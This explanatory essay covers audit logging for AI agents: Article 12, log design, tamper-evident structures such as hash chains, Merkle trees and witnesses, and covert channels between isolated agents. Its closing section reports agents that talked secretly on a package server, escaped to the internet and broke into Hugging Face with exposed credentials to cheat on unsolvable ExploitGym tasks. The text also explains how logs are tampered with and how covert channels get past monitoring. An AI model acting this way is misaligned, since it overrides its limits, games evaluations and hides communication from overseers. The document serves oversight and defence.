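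How much Article 12 requires in the meantime is disputed. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a person who did not really exercise oversight. This is a sensible reading of the purposes of Article 12, but the provision does not mention delegation, and a provider could argue that a more basic log complies.

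The voluntary guidance goes further. Bengio and colleagues ask agent developers to record inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes, and reasoning traces that include rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. That influence is hard to record because a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what influenced it, so the company should store the retrieved text as well. Kühlewind and Birkholz add records of delegation and permission changes, which matter more for the invoice agent's log than extra reasoning text. Their draft, last revised in September 2026, expires in March 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it.

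### What a fuller log costs

Storage is the easiest cost to estimate. Many harnesses send the model the whole conversation again at every step. If each step adds *s* kilobytes and a run has *n* steps, a log that stores every request in full needs

*s* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

kilobytes, whereas one that stores each addition once needs only *s* × *n*. For 50 steps of 8 kilobytes, that is 10.2 megabytes against 0.4. With the invoice agent's 41 payments a month, the difference hardly matters. At a million runs a month, six months of logs would take about 61 terabytes instead of 2.4. The shorter log does not show whether the harness changed earlier text before sending it again, but the company can check this if it also stores a fingerprint of each full request.

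Secrets are a more serious problem, because tool calls can contain passwords and access keys that anyone who reads the log can use. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's advice to secure logs separately because logs are themselves a target for attackers. It is best for the company to remove secrets before writing the entry, since deleting them later may miss the backups. It can replace each key with an identifier so that the auditor can still tell which key the agent used.

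Prompts and tool results often contain personal data too. The invoice agent's could include a supplier's private address or an email about an employee's illness. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest putting only a fingerprint of such content in the shared log and keeping the content elsewhere under tighter control. A plain fingerprint does not protect short entries well. There are only a million possible amounts up to €10,000, counted in cents, so a computer can quickly fingerprint each one and find the match. Adding a long random value before computing the fingerprint prevents this, as long as the company keeps that value secret. If the company later deletes both the content and the random value, the remaining fingerprint reveals almost nothing.

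The identifiers that link records also make people easier to track. If the bank, the supplier and the delivery company all receive the same case number, they could combine their data about Weber's work. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose using a different identifier for each service where the services don't need to match their records, or an encrypted identifier that only the auditor can read.

These drawbacks are a good reason to log selectively. A company that records everything collects data it may never need, and has more to lose if someone steals the log. Nian and colleagues treat cost and privacy as reasons to design records better. They recommend recording the fields that the company's rules depend on and redacting or encrypting sensitive content, but admit they have not established which of these methods preserve enough detail for an audit.

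Whoever chooses which fields to log has to guess what people will later ask. Before anyone had thought of planted instructions, a company might reasonably have decided not to store suppliers' emails, and it then couldn't have found out whether such an instruction had reached the agent. Logging only one run in ten doesn't solve this either. That sample is good enough to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, but there is a 90% chance that it lacks the payment in dispute.

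A reasonable compromise is to keep different parts of the record for different periods. The invoice company could keep the short entry for every payment, approval and refusal for as long as it keeps its accounts, and delete the full text after six months unless a complaint, an error or an investigation gives a reason to keep it longer. A 30-day limit would have been too short for the auditor's question of 20 April. The company should write the retention rule in advance and apply it outside the agent, so that the agent cannot decide which of its own actions to record.

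The company can also give different people access to different parts of the log. Engineers need errors and response times but rarely the suppliers' contracts. The auditor may need to read everything but should not be able to change it. Weber should have a simple list of what the agent has done in his name, because he is more likely than anyone else to recognise a payment he never asked for. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI has recommended a similar "action ledger" for users.

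## Protecting a log against alteration

The invoice company can easily stop its auditor from changing the log. Stopping its engineers is harder, because somebody has to administer the computer that stores the log, and an administrator can usually edit any file on it. An attacker who takes over the agent may want to erase the evidence. File permissions can stop the agent from changing the log, but an outsider who distrusts the whole company needs hashes, signatures and independent witnesses.

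### Separate writers and append-only files

A separate program, such as the tool gateway, should write the log under its own account, and the agent should have no permission to change the file. Some agents lack this protection. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested four popular open-source agents and tampered with the log files of three by sending messages through a chat channel. They counted an attack as successful if it worked once in up to three attempts.

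Linux can also make a file append-only, so that programs can add lines at the end but not change or delete existing ones. An administrator can turn this setting off, edit the file and turn the setting back on. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that cryptography can reveal deletion but not prevent it. To prevent deletion, a company needs hardware that cannot overwrite data, such as a write-once disk or a printer. They cite Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

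Even an append-only log can lose entries by accident. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, had several programs write to one such log at the same time. The log silently lost 9.66% of its records with two writers and 31.32% with eight. Locking the file and waiting for each write to reach the disk stopped the losses in the tests, but made each write take about 4.5 times as long.

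### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a *hash* or fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody has found two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, Dⱼ),

where H is the hash function, Dⱼ is the content of entry j, and Y₀ is a fixed starting value. Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so suppose the invoice company used a toy version. It multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the payment in euros and keeps the last three digits. Starting from 0, the first payment of €1,253 gives 253. The second gives 253 × 37 + 7,400 = 16,761, so its hash is 761. The last column shows the hashes after an employee changes €7,400 to €4,700 and recomputes everything that follows.

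| Entry | Payment | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,253 | 253 | 253 |
| 2 | €7,400, changed to €4,700 | 761 | 061 |
| 3 | €648 | 805 | 905 |
| 4 | €3,185 | 970 | 670 |

If the employee changes only the amount, the second entry no longer matches its hash of 761. If he corrects that hash to 061, the third entry no longer matches its hash, and he has to correct every later hash in the log too. Anyone who noted the original final hash of 970 will then see that the log has changed.

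In the toy version, the employee could easily cheat by also lowering the third payment to €548, which would bring its hash back to 805 and leave the fourth entry untouched. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute with the same hash.

An employee who alters a log can also recompute its whole chain of SHA-256 hashes, which takes a computer very little time. The altered file is then consistent with its hashes. A hash chain therefore protects a log only if someone beyond the employee's reach holds one of the original hashes that come after the altered entry.

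Tampering with the newest entry is especially hard to detect, because no later entry contains its hash. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a recorder for AI agents and tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of the positions, but not at the final event.

### Forward-secure keys

To stop an intruder from recomputing the chain, the logging program can add a *message authentication code* to each entry. This is a value that only someone with a secret key can compute. A permanent key would offer little protection, because an intruder who took over the logging computer would find it there and could rewrite the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey therefore change the key after every entry. In slightly simplified form,

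Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ) and Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ),

where Aⱼ is the key for entry j and Zⱼ is the code stored with that entry. The program deletes Aⱼ as soon as it has computed Aⱼ₊₁.

Suppose an intruder takes over after the fourth payment. He finds A₅, but he can't run the hash function backwards to get A₄ or any earlier key, so he can't forge a code for the altered €7,400 entry. A trusted computer elsewhere has kept A₁ and can compute all the later keys from it to check the log. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described this property in 1997 and called it *forward integrity*.

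The scheme does not protect entries written after the takeover, because the intruder then has the current key and can log whatever he likes. He can also delete old entries, though he can't replace them with valid ones. Schneier and Kelsey end each log with a closing entry so that the trusted computer can detect a log that stops early. A crash can also cut a log short, and the trusted computer may be unable to distinguish it from an attack.

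Anyone who holds A₁ can forge the entire log. If the company runs the trusted computer, forward-secure keys protect it against intruders and perhaps some of its own staff, but they don't protect a supplier or a court against the company.

### Merkle trees

An outsider can instead ask the company to commit publicly to the contents of its log. The company could publish the latest hash of the chain, but checking an old entry against that hash is slow. To check an entry in the middle of a log of a million entries, the auditor would need data on the 500,000 entries after it, which comes to 16 megabytes even at one 32-byte hash per entry.

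A *Merkle tree* makes this proof much shorter by combining hashes in pairs. With eight records, the company computes the hash of each, h₁ to h₈. It then computes h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), and likewise h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. From these it computes h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄) and h₅₋₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈), and finally the *root*, H(h₁₋₄, h₅₋₈). The company signs and publishes the root, so it cannot later deny having issued it.

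To prove that the €7,400 payment is record 2, the company sends the auditor the record and three hashes. This is an *inclusion proof*.

| The auditor computes | Hash the company supplies |
|---|---|
| h₂, from the record itself | None |
| h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) | h₁ |
| h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄) | h₃₄ |
| Root = H(h₁₋₄, h₅₋₈) | h₅₋₈ |

If her result equals the signed root, the record is in the log exactly as she sees it. She learns nothing about the other seven records beyond a few hashes.

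Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a million records needs 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, and at 32 bytes each they take up 640 bytes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) introduced the use of such trees for logs with untrusted operators. For a log of 80 million events, the paper's prototype produced a 3-kilobyte proof, compared with about 800 megabytes for a classic hash chain.

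An inclusion proof applies to only one root. The company could alter an old record, build a new tree and sign a new root, and every inclusion proof against the new root would succeed. To detect this, the auditor needs a *consistency proof*, which shows that the new log contains all the old records unchanged and in the same order.

Suppose she kept the signed root from when the log had six records, R₆ = H(h₁₋₄, h₅₆). The root for eight records is R₈ = H(h₁₋₄, H(h₅₆, h₇₈)). The company sends her h₁₋₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. She computes R₆ from the first two and R₈ from all three, and checks both against the signed roots. If someone had changed record 2 since then, h₁₋₄ would have changed too, and no single value of h₁₋₄ would produce both signed roots.

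### Two readers, two histories

The company could keep two logs from the start. It might show the auditor one that records a €7,400 payment to the furniture supplier, and show the tax office the other, which records the payment as €4,700. Each log has its own signed roots and passes every inclusion and consistency proof, so neither the auditor nor the tax office can detect the fraud alone.

Readers can detect that a company has shown them different logs by comparing the signed roots they received. If two roots cover the same number of records but differ, the company's own signatures prove that it signed two histories. If one log is longer, readers can ask for a consistency proof between the two roots, which the company will be unable to give. The company also cannot merge the two logs later, because no future root could be consistent with both. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026),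 a draft standard for publishing users' encryption keys, calls such a "forked view" permanent and easily detectable, though it is easy to detect only if readers compare what they have seen.

Crosby and Wallach therefore made these comparisons part of the system. Whoever submits an entry must immediately send the resulting root to auditors, who exchange roots and demand proofs. At least one auditor must be honest, and some auditor must check every root. If the operator knows that nobody will check a root, it can tamper with the entries that depend on that root.

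The best-known application is *Certificate Transparency*, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates that someone else obtained for their sites. According to the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who has received a signed timestamp from a log can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the log fails to supply one, that is evidence that it is not operating correctly. The timestamp is only a promise to include the certificate, so someone still has to check that the log did so. Filippo Valsorda notes that users of newer transparency logs check the inclusion proof itself.

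Newer logs also use outside *witnesses*. A witness stores the last root it saw and signs the next one only if it receives a correct consistency proof between the two. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures. Any two groups of four have at least three members in common, so at least three witnesses would have to break the rules before the company could get two conflicting histories accepted. In general, any two groups of N out of M witnesses share at least 2N − M members.

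This works only if readers rely on the same pool of witnesses. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that develops such logs, warns that if two readers trust entirely different witnesses, the operator could show each reader a different tree without anyone noticing. The company should therefore not be allowed to choose different witnesses for the auditor and the tax office.

Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* stresses that witnesses do not examine a log's contents. They would sign a root even if it covered a false invoice.

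### Missing, false and recently deleted entries

These methods cannot show whether every event was recorded. If the agent bypasses the gateway and pays the supplier with a saved bank key, the payment is missing from the log, but the chain has no gap and every proof succeeds. The methods also cannot show whether an entry was true when it was written, which is a common problem with agent transcripts.

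These methods also protect the newest entries least. Someone who controls the log can delete the latest entries before anyone outside has seen them. How many they can delete depends on the method.

| Protection | Recent entries that someone could remove without leaving proof |
|---|---|
| Append-only file | Any number, for someone with administrator rights |
| Hash chain | All those after the last hash that an outsider holds |
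| Forward-secure keys | All those since the last contact with the trusted computer, if the log then stops as it would after a crash |
| Signed Merkle roots | All those after the last root that an outsider holds |
| Witnesses | All those after the last root that enough witnesses signed |

The company can shorten this exposed period by publishing roots more often. It should publish them at fixed times rather than after a fixed number of entries. If the invoice agent's log contained only its 41 payments a month, a root for every 100 entries would appear about every two and a half months. Outsiders should also watch for late roots, because an operator who wants to remove an entry has a reason to delay the next root.

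### When an entry is safe from a crash

An entry can also disappear before it reaches the disk. To save time, many programs hold new data in memory and write it to disk later. Suppose the gateway sends the €7,400 payment to the bank at 11:24:07, puts the log entry in memory, and crashes before writing it to disk. The payment goes through, but the entry is lost, and no hash or signature can recover it.

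*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) examines the moment when a logging system lets the calling program proceed, known as the acknowledgement point. If this comes before the entry is on disk, a crash can erase the evidence of an action that has already happened, but waiting for the disk delays every action. Beshane's prototype gives the caller a signed receipt showing whether the entry had reached the disk. If a write fails, the prototype stops accepting requests, since skipping the entry would leave a gap in the numbering.

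A payment gateway should log each request and wait until the entry is saved to disk before contacting the bank. A crash may then leave a request in the log without a result, but the auditor can find the result in the bank statement. If the gateway contacts the bank first, a crash may leave a payment with no log entry, and nothing in the log will prompt anyone to look for it.

Beshane measured the overhead of waiting on an Apple M4 Pro computer, using 2,048-byte prompts and four threads running requests in parallel. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the overhead of hashing and signing 10,000 synthetic agent events, such as file edits, database queries and approvals, on an Apple M-series machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

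| Source | What the program did for each entry | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Plain log, no protection | 20.3 microseconds |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Hash chain, Merkle tree and signed roots for a blockchain | 47.6 microseconds |
| Beshane | Signed receipt, entry still in memory | 141.9 microseconds |
| Beshane | Signed receipt after the entry reached the disk | 16.0 milliseconds |

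Waiting for the disk made an entry more than 100 times slower, whereas the cryptography added almost no time. Entries spent much of the 16 milliseconds in a queue, because the prototype writes them one at a time to keep them in order. The wait was about 4 milliseconds with one thread and about 32 with eight, but the prototype completed roughly 240 writes a second in every case. That rate would seriously limit a busy online service, but it would not noticeably slow the invoice agent, whose model takes at least a second to reply.

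Bindschaedler and colleagues also found that the slowest 1% of entries took about 30 milliseconds or more. Every hundredth entry closed a batch, and the recorder then had to build the tree and sign the root. They expect a working system to send the root in the background. The protected log took 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for the plain one. The protection added about 14 microseconds per event in five real runs of a coding agent, which had only 38 events in total.

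Both sets of figures come from prototypes on a single computer, and the table doesn't allow a direct comparison. Beshane tested one simple policy rule, without a network or a real model. The guarantee assumes that the disk has stored data when it reports that it has. The prototype replaces an earlier version, and the released code did not reproduce the performance claims published for that version.

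### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a hash of that program with a key built into the chip. An outsider can compare this hash with the hash of a published version. This process, called *attestation*, would let a supplier check that the company's gateway was running the published code, including the part that logs every payment.

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose attestation as a way to make unrecorded actions harder, though they have not built it. It would work best if the bank key existed only inside the protected gateway, because the agent then couldn't pay by another route. Attestation shows which program was running, but not whether the program had faults or the data it received was true.

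The supplier also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key. The company keeps the machine in its own building, so a dishonest operator would have ample opportunity to try to extract it. Crosby and Wallach preferred proofs that outsiders can check, because these require simpler assumptions than relying on hardware to withstand an attacker with complete physical access.

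### Public blockchains

A public blockchain is a shared record that many independent computers maintain, so no single party can easily rewrite it. The company can store its Merkle roots there, which is called *anchoring*. An anchored root proves that the company had committed to a particular log by a certain time. Anchoring also exposes a second version of the log, if readers know which blockchain account belongs to the company. In the *Agent Flight Recorder* tests, anchoring was the only layer that revealed forked logs, and it did so in all ten cases. This result follows from the design and is not an estimate of how well the recorder would withstand a resourceful attacker.

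The cost depends heavily on the network. For 100,000 events with one root per 100 events, Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated a cost of $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the fees, which fluctuate.

Readers no longer have to trust a particular witness or auditor, but they rely on the blockchain staying available and its records staying fixed. Someone must also keep the log itself, because a root is only 32 bytes. If the company loses the entries, readers can use the root to show that a log existed but can't recover what was in it.

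### When an independent copy is enough

A simple copy of the log is often the better choice. Schneier and Kelsey concede that their scheme is unnecessary if the logging computer has a fast, reliable and permanent connection to a trusted one, because it can then send each entry there as it is written. The copy also preserves the content of the entries, which a root hash does not. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. If two companies have agreed on an auditor beforehand, a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues see a case for a public blockchain mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed on anyone to trust.

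The invoice company could send each entry to an archive run by its outside accountants, whose staff do not report to the finance department. The company's administrators must not have the password to that archive, or they could alter both copies. If the entries are too sensitive to share, the company can send a signed root every hour and keep the full log itself. The accountants could detect a change to any entry covered by a root they hold, but could not restore the original entry.

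## Looking for communication that the log does not show

Even a log that nobody can alter covers only events that happen at the points it monitors. Suppose the invoice company adds a second agent that searches the web for cheaper suppliers. The invoice agent can read the company's bank key, and the web agent can post to any website, so the company forbids all communication between them. The gateway's log shows no messages between them, but the auditor wants to know whether information could have passed between them anyway.

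### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else wrote. The *confinement problem* is how to run that program so that it cannot pass the data to anyone but the customer. The customer can tell from wrong results that the program did its job badly, but a leak will generally leave no sign.

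Lampson listed several ways a program could leak data even when the access controls work. It could write the data to a file that the program's owner can read, or encode it in the bill for its services. It could also use file locks, which on some systems prevent anyone from writing to a file while another program is reading it. A program that may only read files could then send a signal by opening or closing one, and an outside program could detect the signal by trying to write to the file. The leaking program could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another program could detect the system slowing down.

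Lampson called only the last of these a covert channel, because nobody intended the system's load to carry information. Later authors use the term more broadly and distinguish two types. In a *storage channel*, one program changes something stored in the system and another detects the change, as with the file lock. In a *timing channel*, one program changes how long something takes and another measures the delay. The National Computer Security Center's guide to covert channels, part of *The Rainbow Books*, says that the two types do not differ fundamentally in theory. The distinction is still useful to an auditor, because a log may contain the stored change but is less likely to contain the delay.

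Forbidding a program to call any other program would prevent all leaks, but Lampson considered this rule impractical. He proposed instead that the customer determine everything the program puts into such a channel. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from published prices. The invoice company can apply the same idea by having the payment service take each amount from the order and always pay on the due date. The agent can then no longer reveal the company's cash balance by paying early or late.

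### No entry, an ordinary entry or an unread one

A log can fail to reveal communication in three ways, and each needs a different response.

Some channels leave no entry in the log. If the two agents share a server, one can send a signal by slowing the server down, and the other can read it by timing the server's replies. A typical log doesn't record who noticed the delay. More logging helps only if the signal can be captured somewhere. *The Rainbow Books* describes auditing as impractical for some timing channels that run through shared processors and memory. The company would have to remove such a channel or slow it down.

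Other channels leave entries that look like ordinary work. If the invoice agent signals by installing a certain software package, the log will correctly record the installation, but the auditor can't tell from the entry whether the agent needed the package. Adding more fields is unlikely to help. She can test whether the agent's choices change when the secret changes, as she did with the payment dates, or the company can choose the packages itself. An agent's written output can also contain a message that an ordinary reader would not notice.

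An open channel may go unnoticed because nobody watches it. Two agents might leave plain-text messages in a shared folder or a comment field, and the log might contain every word. The company then needs to assign someone to read the entries or remove the agents' permission to write there. This is usually the easiest of the three problems to fix, so it makes sense to look for open channels first.

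### Kemmerer's shared resource matrix

Until the early 1980s, most methods of looking for covert channels were informal. In 1983, Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* proposed a procedure that can start from a plain-English description of a system and continue through to its code. Applied to agents, it works as follows.

1. List every resource that more than one agent can change or observe, and divide it into attributes. A file's size and its lock are separate attributes, because an agent may be able to see only one of them.
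2. List every operation the agents can trigger. Mark each attribute with R where an operation refers to it and M where an operation modifies it.
3. Add indirect references. If listing the files reveals an attribute that another operation set on the basis of a password, the list may reveal something about the password. Repeat this until no new marks appear.
4. Set aside attributes that lack either an R or an M. For each of the others, examine every pair of agents that policy keeps apart, and ask whether one can change the attribute and the other can detect the change.
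5. Decide whether the agents already have a permitted way to communicate, whether the change reveals nothing useful, whether an agent can detect only its own changes, or whether there is a potential channel. For a potential channel, check whether the agents could really use it, and estimate how fast it is.

Suppose the company's two agents run on separate machines but install software through the same package cache, a server that stores copies of downloaded packages for reuse. In a similar real case, OpenAI gave agents access to an internally hosted package manager, while most of its training and evaluation settings were meant to isolate agents from one another. METR (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 such agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

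In the company's cache, agents can edit a package's description, install a package, and list the packages with their descriptions. When the disk is full, the cache deletes the packages that have gone longest without being installed.

| Attribute | Edit description | Install | List | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package description | M | | R | |
| Which packages are in the cache | | R, M | R | R, M |
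| Time of last installation | | M, (R) | (R) | R |
| Administrator's log | M | M | M | M |

Neither agent can see when someone last installed a package. But the clean-up uses that time to decide which packages to delete, and the agents can see which packages remain. That is why the third row has two indirect references. The company would miss this path if it looked only at what each operation displays.

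The auditor can set aside the administrator's log, since neither agent can read it. She then examines the other attributes for communication from the invoice agent to the web agent.

| Attribute | How the invoice agent can change it | How the web agent can observe it | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package description | By editing the text | By listing packages | Open channel, which the access rules should have closed |
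| Which packages are in the cache | By installing one that was missing | By listing packages | Potential storage channel |
| Time of last installation | By installing a package again | By checking which packages survive a clean-up | Potential storage channel, but slow and dependent on a full disk |

She should also check for signals in the opposite direction, from the web agent to the invoice agent. *The Rainbow Books* gives a similar example, in which an accounts payable program contains hidden malicious code. A less trusted user sends the program instructions through a covert channel, and it issues cheques for questionable reasons. If the web agent can signal the invoice agent, instructions from a website might reach the company's payments in the same way.

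The cache may also have a timing channel, because a package usually takes longer to install if the cache has to download it first. *Detecting Covert Channels*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Texas, says that the matrix works for storage channels but not for timing channels. Kemmerer did use it to find a timing channel, after adding a clock and an operation that lets a program give up the processor early. Because the matrix covers only what the auditor puts in it, she should add a row for response time and check whether the agents have a clock.

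### How much a channel can carry

A channel's *capacity* is the highest rate at which it can carry information without errors. *The Rainbow Books* recommends calculating it as if the sender and receiver had the system to themselves, because other users may slow them down one day and not the next.

At one bit every ten seconds, a 256-bit encryption key takes 256 × 10 = 2,560 seconds, or about 43 minutes. This assumes that every bit arrives correctly. If random interference flips a share *p* of the bits, the capacity falls to

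C = r × (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and *r* is the rate at which the sender transmits bits. For p = 0.1, H(p) is about 0.469, which leaves 53% of the original capacity. The minimum time for the key rises from 43 to about 80 minutes. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because the formula gives a limit that error-correcting codes approach only for long messages.

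The loss is much larger than 10% because the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong, so the sender must add enough redundancy to correct them. The key still gets through. Interference would have to flip about a third of the bits before sending the key took more than eight hours. Capacity reaches zero only when half the bits are wrong, since the receiver could then do as well by guessing.

Covert channels on the same computer can differ widely in speed. For a version of the Unix-like system Xenix on an IBM computer, *The Rainbow Books* calculated that a channel through a table of file records could carry about 48 bits a second, and one through directories about half a bit. Timing channels can be faster. Kemmerer calculated that two programs taking turns on one processor, with a switching time of one millisecond and a clock accurate to a microsecond, could reach about 6,400 bits a second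 under ideal conditions.

Several slow channels can also add up to a fast one. If two agents could use 100 attributes at once, each at one bit in ten seconds, they could transfer the 256-bit key in 26 seconds. Limiting each channel separately would not prevent this, so the company needs to limit their combined rate.

### What the 1985 criteria asked for

The US Department of Defense used the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (1985) to rate the security of computer systems. The criteria include *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which calls a rate above 100 bits a second "high" because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It describes channels below one bit a second as acceptable in most settings. For channels that may exceed one bit in ten seconds, a system "should provide, wherever possible, the capability to audit" their use.

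This recommendation concerns only the ability to audit, so a system could follow it without anyone ever switching the auditing on. The criteria do require systems in class B2 and above to be able to audit the identified events that someone could use to exploit a covert storage channel, but *The Rainbow Books* points out that even this requirement doesn't oblige anyone to carry out the audit. Developers of these systems must also document the capacity of known channels whose use the audit cannot detect.

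The guideline justifies the ten-second threshold only in general terms, as a compromise between security and performance. *The Rainbow Books* criticises the fixed limits and argues that the right limit depends on the secret. In one example, a system processes up to 10,000 satellite images, and a channel of 10,000 bits a second could leak about 18 of them an hour. Leaking the whole set would take more than three weeks, and an audit would very probably detect a leak that lasted that long. The guide considers the channel a negligible threat.

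Its opposite example is a 64-bit encryption key that remains valid for eight hours. At one bit every ten seconds, the key leaks in less than 11 minutes, which leaves little time to notice. The guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits a second, so that the key would expire before all of it had leaked. For a 256-bit key with the same lifetime, the limit would be about 0.009 bits a second, less than a tenth of the rate at which the 1985 guideline recommends auditing.

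### Closing, slowing or auditing a channel

| Remedy | Use in the package cache | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the shared resource | Install all software in advance and block access to the cache | Staff must prepare a new version whenever an agent needs another package | Any other shared resources |
| Partition it | Give each agent its own cache | Duplicate storage and downloads | The shared network, and perhaps shared hardware |
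| Add noise | Delay replies at random; add and delete packages at random | Slower installations and more traffic | A slower channel |
| Limit its rate | Restrict new packages and update the visible list less often | Agents wait for the software they need | A channel with a known upper limit |
| Audit its use | Review installations and edited descriptions | Staff time and false alarms | Any leak that finishes before the review |

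The company should probably give each agent its own cache. This closes all three storage channels, including the indirect one, and disk space is cheap. Partitioning other resources can waste much more, because one user's idle capacity cannot be used by another. Some hardware cannot be divided between users, but *The Rainbow Books* suggests dividing its use by time, so that programs run at the same time only if they have the same security level. In the worst case, this would leave all but one processor idle.

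If a system numbers programs or files in sequence, a program can tell from gaps in the numbers whether another program has been active. Assigning the numbers at random adds noise that can reduce this channel to almost nothing, with a negligible loss of performance. *Fuzzy time*, which makes a program's clock slightly unreliable, slowed one system by only 5% to 6%. Adding dummy programs that disturb the channel can reduce typical capacities by up to about 75%, but it slows down the whole computer.

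However, noise seldom closes a channel completely. Lampson noted that a suitable code can get a message through as long as a program has some effect on the system, however small. On Multicians, a website about the early operating system Multics, a developer recalls a demonstration in which one process reproduced the words "trojan horse" from another, with a few wrong letters. Noise does reduce a channel's capacity, and a 10% error rate nearly halves it, but noise alone would not have stopped the message.

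Anyone setting a rate limit has to consider how many choices each event offers. Suppose the company lets the invoice agent add only one new package a day, from a public collection of a million. Each choice can convey log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, so the agent could send the 256-bit key in 13 days. Counting each choice as one bit would give an estimate of more than eight months. An approved list of 16 packages would reduce each choice to 4 bits.

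The effect of the delay also depends on where the company puts it. Some channels work by using up a resource so that the other program gets an error when it asks for more. Ordinary programs rarely get this error, so delaying it would slow them down very little. A delay on every installation, however, would slow down normal work too.

Auditing takes little computing time, but it requires someone to distinguish a signal from ordinary use. *The Rainbow Books* describes this as a fundamental difficulty, because the same operation can serve both purposes. The sender can also encrypt the information first, so an auditor who finds the signal generally cannot tell what leaked, though she may be able to estimate how much. The company should not rely on auditing alone to protect the bank key, because a reviewer who checks the log once a day will probably find the signal only after the key has leaked.

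### Known channels and unknown ones

A careful search lets the auditor calculate an upper limit on how much information could have leaked through the channels she has found. If all of them together can carry at most 0.1 bits a second, then no more than 2,880 bits could have leaked through them in an eight-hour day. That is enough for eleven 256-bit keys but far too little for a scanned contract. The limit doesn't depend on what the agents intended or how cleverly they encoded the information.

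She cannot conclude that no other channels exist. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Kemmerer states that his matrix increases assurance but does not guarantee that every channel has been found. The matrix contains only the attributes that its author thought of. Ordinary testing may not reveal the missing attributes because, as *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains, a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly.

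The result also depends on the documents the auditor works from. *The Rainbow Books* compares two searches of Xenix for the same three variables, one using the reference manuals and the other an automated analysis of the source code. The search using the manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. An earlier analysis of the source code by hand took two programmer-years. Even a complete analysis of the code would miss channels that arise in the hardware.

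Automated tools can also produce many false alarms. One tool flagged 68 possible information flows in a secure operating system, of which only 14 led to covert channels. Another flagged 117 in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false. Reviewers with a long list of false alarms may dismiss a real channel, so the auditor should record why she ruled out each candidate.

A proof of noninterference would cover every channel between two agents, but only in the formal model, and the real system may contain details that the model omits. In Kemmerer's example, the model puts no size limit on the list of programs reading a file, and adding a program to the list gives that program no new information. In a working system, the list could fill up and produce an error, which would create another channel.

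A software update can also add a channel without introducing a fault. Multics let users delete a directory that still had files in it, but Unix refuses. A user who is refused learns that the directory isn't empty, even if he isn't allowed to see the files, so someone else can signal to him by adding and removing them. The company would therefore have to search again if a new version of the package cache refused requests that the old one accepted.

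## Reconstructing an incident from its records

In May 2026, AI agents at OpenAI began leaving messages for one another on a server meant only to supply them with software packages. The first messages were in plain text, so anyone who looked in the right place could have read them. The messages led to the agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI realized this only afterward.

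The break-in happened during ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve their task looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet through the package server, found Hugging Face credentials exposed online, and entered Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

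### What the records held and what people knew

The table sets the contents of the records beside what people had understood by each date. It follows OpenAI's own account.

| Date in 2026 | Events in the records | What people understood |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | First known message-board post, in which an agent asks for a missing file | OpenAI reports no reaction |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server | Around this date, one internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
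| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and find the message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The server has failed under heavy agent activity and contains an unauthorised user account | Responders recognise that someone has taken control of the server; the leaders of incident response do not see the significance of the messages |
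| 8 July | Agents start a new board on the rebuilt server | OpenAI reports no reaction |
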